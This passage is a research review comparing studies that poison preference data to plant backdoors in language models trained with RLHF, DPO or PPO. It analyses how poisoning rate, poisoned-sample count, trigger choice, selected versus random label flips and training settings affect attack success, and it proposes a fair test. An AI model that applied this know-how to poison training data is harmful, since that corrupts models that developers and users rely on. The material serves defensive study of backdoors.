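| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | Best-of-n, FLAN-T5 11B | 349,000 | 1% | 3,500 | New pairs on random prompts | No | Yes | At least 10% of top-ranked answers, and rising |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, helpful-base | Best-of-n, FLAN-T5 11B | 44,000 | 4.6% | 2,000 | New pairs on random prompts | No | Yes | As above |
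| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 42,537 | 4% | 1,701 | Random | Yes | Not stated | GPT-4 rating and gap in clean reward score |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | 42,537 | 0.5% | 212 | Selected | Yes | Not stated | As above |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Mistral 7B | 42,537 | 25% | 10,634 | Selected | No | Not stated | As above |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 42,537 | 1.5% | 638 | Random | Yes | No | Share of harmful requests answered |
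| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO, Llama 3 8B | 42,537 | 5% | 2,127 | Random | Yes | Yes | As above |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO, Zephyr 7B | 10,100 | 1% | 100 | Written for the attack | No | No | Share of multiple-choice questions |

On harmless-base, 0.5% is about 212 comparisons, 2% is about 850 and 5% is about 2,130. On the much larger Stanford dataset, 1% is about 3,500. The 1% attack therefore used over one and a half times as many poisoned comparisons as the 5% attack on harmless-base, and 16 times as many as the 0.5% attack.

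The percentages also have different denominators. Sanderson and colleagues give their SFT rates as shares of the refusals alone, so their 2% is 0.4% of all the training data at that stage. Rando and Tramèr at one point misprint the rate for 212 comparisons as 0.05%, a tenth of the true figure.

Whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters more depends on the attacker. An annotator who handles a fixed share of a company's comparisons can poison more pairs as the dataset grows, so the rate describes their capacity well. Someone who adds pairs to a public dataset has to write each one, so the count is a better measure of their effort.

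### Rate or count

Rando and Tramèr concluded from their two-epoch run that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. But they never varied the dataset size, so across their standard runs the rate and the count always rose together.

Hillel and colleagues varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately, by mixing different numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples, and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, Zephyr 7B chose a false financial claim in 73% of multiple-choice trials, compared with 34% without poison. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions and so cancels little of the effect. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found in *Poisoning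 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that success depends on the number of malicious examples in a training corpus, not their share.

That result doesn't directly apply to PPO, where the policy never trains on the poisoned responses. The number of poisoned examples that is enough on one measure may also not be enough on another. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about invented entities and false news, the models reverted to their original answers at poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, in datasets of up to 5,000 examples. It took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to get the false claim into 16% of answers.

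Part of the disagreement may come from how developers decide when to stop training. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Harmless-base contains 212 poisoned comparisons, and a full pass through the dataset takes about 2,660 batches of 16. If the dataset were ten times larger but had the same 212 poisoned comparisons, a full pass would still include them all, but 2,660 batches would include only about 21. The number of poisoned comparisons therefore matters more if a developer trains for a fixed number of passes, and the poisoning rate matters more if the number of steps is fixed.

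### What the attacker knows and wants

Hillel and colleagues also show that an attacker's access affects success even when the rate and number of poisoned examples stay the same. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, an attacker with direct access to the training data succeeded in 97% of multiple-choice trials. An attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers reached 51% with one strategy and 65% with another, up from 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker who could use a policy trained on clean data needed about one-eighth as much poisoned data on Llama 2.

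A trigger makes a similarly large difference. The 0.5% attack on DPO used one, while the 25% attack in the same paper did not. The choice of trigger matters too. Fu and colleagues tested eight triggers in an attack to promote Tesla, each at a 3% poisoning rate. On Llama 3 8B, a short, ordinary question raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 percentage points, while the out-of-place capitalized word that Rando and Tramèr used raised them by 96.6 points. On Qwen 1.5 14B, the same triggers raised mentions by 65 and 99 points, respectively.

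By contrast, Rando and Tramèr found that the choice of trigger hardly affected their reward models. Triggers that all reverse a reward model's preferences may therefore differ in how well they work on a policy trained with DPO. Sanderson and colleagues used the same ordinary sentence as the trigger for DPO and PPO, so the trigger can't explain the gap they found between the two. But that choice makes their rates harder to compare with those from studies that used a rare string.

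The attack's goal also affects the rate, so an attack without a trigger doesn't always need as much as 25%. On helpful-base, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs and used no trigger. The untriggered attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped more than 10,600 labels in a dataset of nearly the same size. The first attack only had to make the model mention a name, which ordinary comparisons neither favor nor discourage, while the second had to make the model harmful in general, contrary to what the clean comparisons taught it. A narrower goal also lowered the rate for Rando and Tramèr, whose attack on requests about murder worked at 3%, or about 1,280 comparisons.

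### How the researchers trained the model

More passes over the data can turn a failed attack into a successful one. After two epochs of DPO on Llama 2 with random flips, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a gap in clean reward score of 0.41 at a 4% poisoning rate and 2.12 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr also first saw a backdoor after PPO at 5%. After five epochs of DPO, the gaps were 3.02 at 4% and 4.26 at 5%, so a researcher who trained for five epochs would have put the threshold at 4% or below.

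β may explain why two direct comparisons of DPO and PPO disagree. Pathmanathan and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both methods and found that random poison affected them about equally. Sanderson and colleagues, who found PPO much harder to poison, gave PPO the higher β. The poisoning rates differed too, since the first team tested 10% and the second found that PPO resisted poisoned comparisons alone at 5%.

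The two teams' DPO results also differ, although both used β = 0.1 and randomly flipped labels in harmless-base. Random flips at a 1% rate had little effect on Llama 2 even after five epochs, whereas a 1.5% rate produced a 92.8% success rate on Qwen3 1.7B after one epoch. One likely reason is that Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8, which limits the change to each adapted weight matrix to at most eight independent directions, while Sanderson and colleagues updated every weight.

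The learning rate may have widened that difference, because LoRA usually needs a higher one than full training. Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 128 for their PPO runs, with a learning rate 16 times the one they used for full DPO training, to match the performance of full training. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a learning rate for LoRA that was less than three times that of the full DPO runs, so their models may have learned more slowly from both clean and poisoned comparisons. No study has varied only LoRA, so this is a guess.

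The choice of direct method seems to matter less than the choice of trigger. Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and four related losses on the same kind of data, poisoned to make answers less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appears. IPO, the most resistant of the five, reduced the average damage by about a quarter compared with DPO. By comparison, changing the trigger in the Tesla attack on Llama 3 8B changed the result 17-fold.

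### How the researchers measured success

Rando and Tramèr looked for a visible drop in clean reward scores, while Sanderson and colleagues counted the triggered requests the model complied with. A backdoor that works only some of the time can be hard to detect from an average score. For example, if a harmful answer scores 6 points below a refusal and the model complies with 10% of triggered requests, the average falls by only 0.6 points.

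A gap of that size can be noise. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, where the attack had no clear effect, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured gaps on Mistral from about zero to 0.67. A researcher looking at averages could therefore reasonably conclude that the attack had failed, though a 10% success rate would have met Baumgärtner and colleagues' cut-off.

Counting compliance has the opposite weakness, because an answer that only offers to help counts in full but may barely lower the clean reward score. The two measures can therefore give different thresholds for the same answers.

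### A threshold is partly a choice of cut-off

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, the result was

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate, both written as fractions. If the logarithm is natural, the equation gives 4.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, close to the 5.6-point increase they measured in their main experiment.

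On this curve, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by about 4.2, at any starting rate. The curve has no distinct point where the attack begins to work, so the threshold depends on how many mentions a researcher requires to call the attack successful.

| Required share of answers | Poisoning rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |

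Three teams with identical results could therefore report thresholds that differ by more than a factor of two. A smooth curve can also look like a sudden jump. This one rises from 19% at a poisoning rate of 4% to 79% at 5%, so a team that tested only those two rates might well conclude that the backdoor appears at 5%.

The equations are only rough. The one for Trump on Llama 3 8B predicts mentions in nearly 190% of answers at a 3% poisoning rate, whereas a real curve has to level off as it nears 100%. The one for Tesla on Qwen 1.5 14B predicts 6.5%, while the main experiment found an increase of 65 points. But the difficulty with thresholds doesn't depend on the exact formula, because the researcher has to choose a cut-off whenever the response is gradual.

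Reported poisoning rates also depend on which rates were tested. For random flips, Pathmanathan and colleagues tested nothing between 1% and 4%. After five epochs on Llama 2, the attack was weak at 1% and strong at 4%, so it could have started to work anywhere in between. Sanderson and colleagues succeeded at 1.5%, which is within that range, so the two DPO results may not conflict.

### Rereading 0.5% against 4% or 5%

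For a universal attack, the comparable poisoning rates are 0.5% for DPO and 5% for PPO, a tenfold difference. The best-known comparison in this literature instead uses at least 4% for PPO, a figure Pathmanathan and colleagues give as 4% in their abstract and 3–4% in their introduction. Rando and Tramèr saw no working backdoor at 4% in their standard runs, and their successes at 3% involved either a second epoch or a single topic.

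| | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5% | No established threshold |
| DPO, five epochs | 4%, with nothing tested between 1% and 4% | 0.5% |

Comparing PPO with random flips to DPO with selected flips changes both the training method and how the flips are chosen. Switching from PPO to DPO while keeping the flips random lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to 4%, a factor of 1.25. Switching from random to selected flips within DPO lowers it from 4% to 0.5%, a factor of 8. On these figures, selection accounts for almost all of the tenfold difference.

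The split is less certain than those factors imply, because the threshold for random flips in DPO could be well below 4%. Linear interpolation between the clean reward gaps at 1% and 4% random flips gives another estimate of the effect of selection. It suggests that matching a selected 0.5% would take random flips of about 3.4% for Llama 2, 2.3% for Mistral and 1.6% for Gemma. By this estimate, selection reduced the number of flips needed by factors of roughly 7, 5 and 3, respectively. These are still large effects, but on Gemma other causes would have to explain more of the tenfold difference.

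Reported poisoning rates differ partly because training lengths differ. Over five epochs, the model trained on the 212 selected comparisons 1,060 times in all, while the policy in the standard PPO run received about 2,130 triggered prompts once each. The PPO count is about twice as high, although repeating an example helps an attacker less than adding a new one. After two epochs, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the comparisons had a clear effect only on Gemma. Mistral showed a clear effect at about 1%, with a reward gap of 3.59, while Llama 2's gap at 1% was only 1.32.

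The 2026 results point to a larger role for the training method. Sanderson and colleagues chose the flips at random in both pipelines, so selection can't explain the gap they found. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons was enough for the attack to succeed against DPO, while 10% was not against PPO, even with poisoned SFT data, a difference of more than sixfold.

Some of that difference must come from the higher β in the PPO runs, and some may come from LoRA. Only the smallest model was resistant, as the larger ones were successfully poisoned at 5% when the SFT data was poisoned. This later experiment, rather than the contrast between 0.5% and 5%, provides decent evidence that PPO is harder to poison in some settings. Neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of how much harder it is.

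### A fair test

A fair test would start both pipelines, including the reward model, from the same SFT model and use the same comparisons with the same labels flipped. Researchers would run the test twice, once after clean SFT and once after SFT with a stated number of poisoned examples. Before preference training, they would sample each SFT model many times on triggered prompts to measure how often it already produces the target behaviour.

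The attackers would also need to be equally well informed. The experiment would use three sets of flipped comparisons. The first would be chosen at random. The second would contain the comparisons expected to damage DPO most, selected using a policy trained on clean data. The third would contain those expected to damage PPO most, selected using a clean reward model and samples from the starting policy. Training both pipelines on all three sets would fill the empty cell in the table above and show whether comparisons that work well against one method also work against the other.

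Reward-model RLHF and DPO move away from the reference policy at different speeds, even with the same β and number of epochs, so it would be better to match how far they move. Researchers could adjust each method on clean data until its policy reaches the same KL divergence from the reference policy on ordinary prompts, at similar quality, and then keep those settings for the poisoned runs. Matching on triggered prompts would be a mistake, because movement there is part of the attack's intended effect. Both methods should also use full training, or both should use LoRA with the same rank and a learning rate tuned for each.

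To separate rate from count, the test needs at least two dataset sizes. With harmless-base, three conditions would be enough:

| Poisoned comparisons | Dataset size | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 42,537 | 0.5% |
| 212 | 4,250 | 5% |
| 2,127 | 42,537 | 5% |

If success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, the two conditions with 212 of them should give similar results, whereas if it depends on the rate, the two conditions at 5% should. Researchers would have to run these conditions once with a fixed number of passes over the data and once with a fixed number of training steps, because the answer may depend on which they hold constant.

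The results should plot full curves of attack success against the amount of poison, and report the share of harmful answers and the clean reward score for prompts with and without the trigger. Several random seeds are essential near the threshold. With 250 test prompts, a measured success rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone, and a second training run could differ by much more. For PPO, the reward model's margins on triggered pairs would help show whether a failed attack didn't corrupt the reward model, or corrupted it but didn't carry over to the policy.

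Such a test would take 180 training runs, one for each combination of two pipelines, three sets of flips, five poisoning rates, two SFT models and three seeds. Training the reward models and repeating the test on the smaller dataset would add more. A much smaller experiment could resolve the main uncertainty in the 0.5% figure by running PPO on flips chosen for PPO, at rates of 0.5% and 1%, with a few seeds each.
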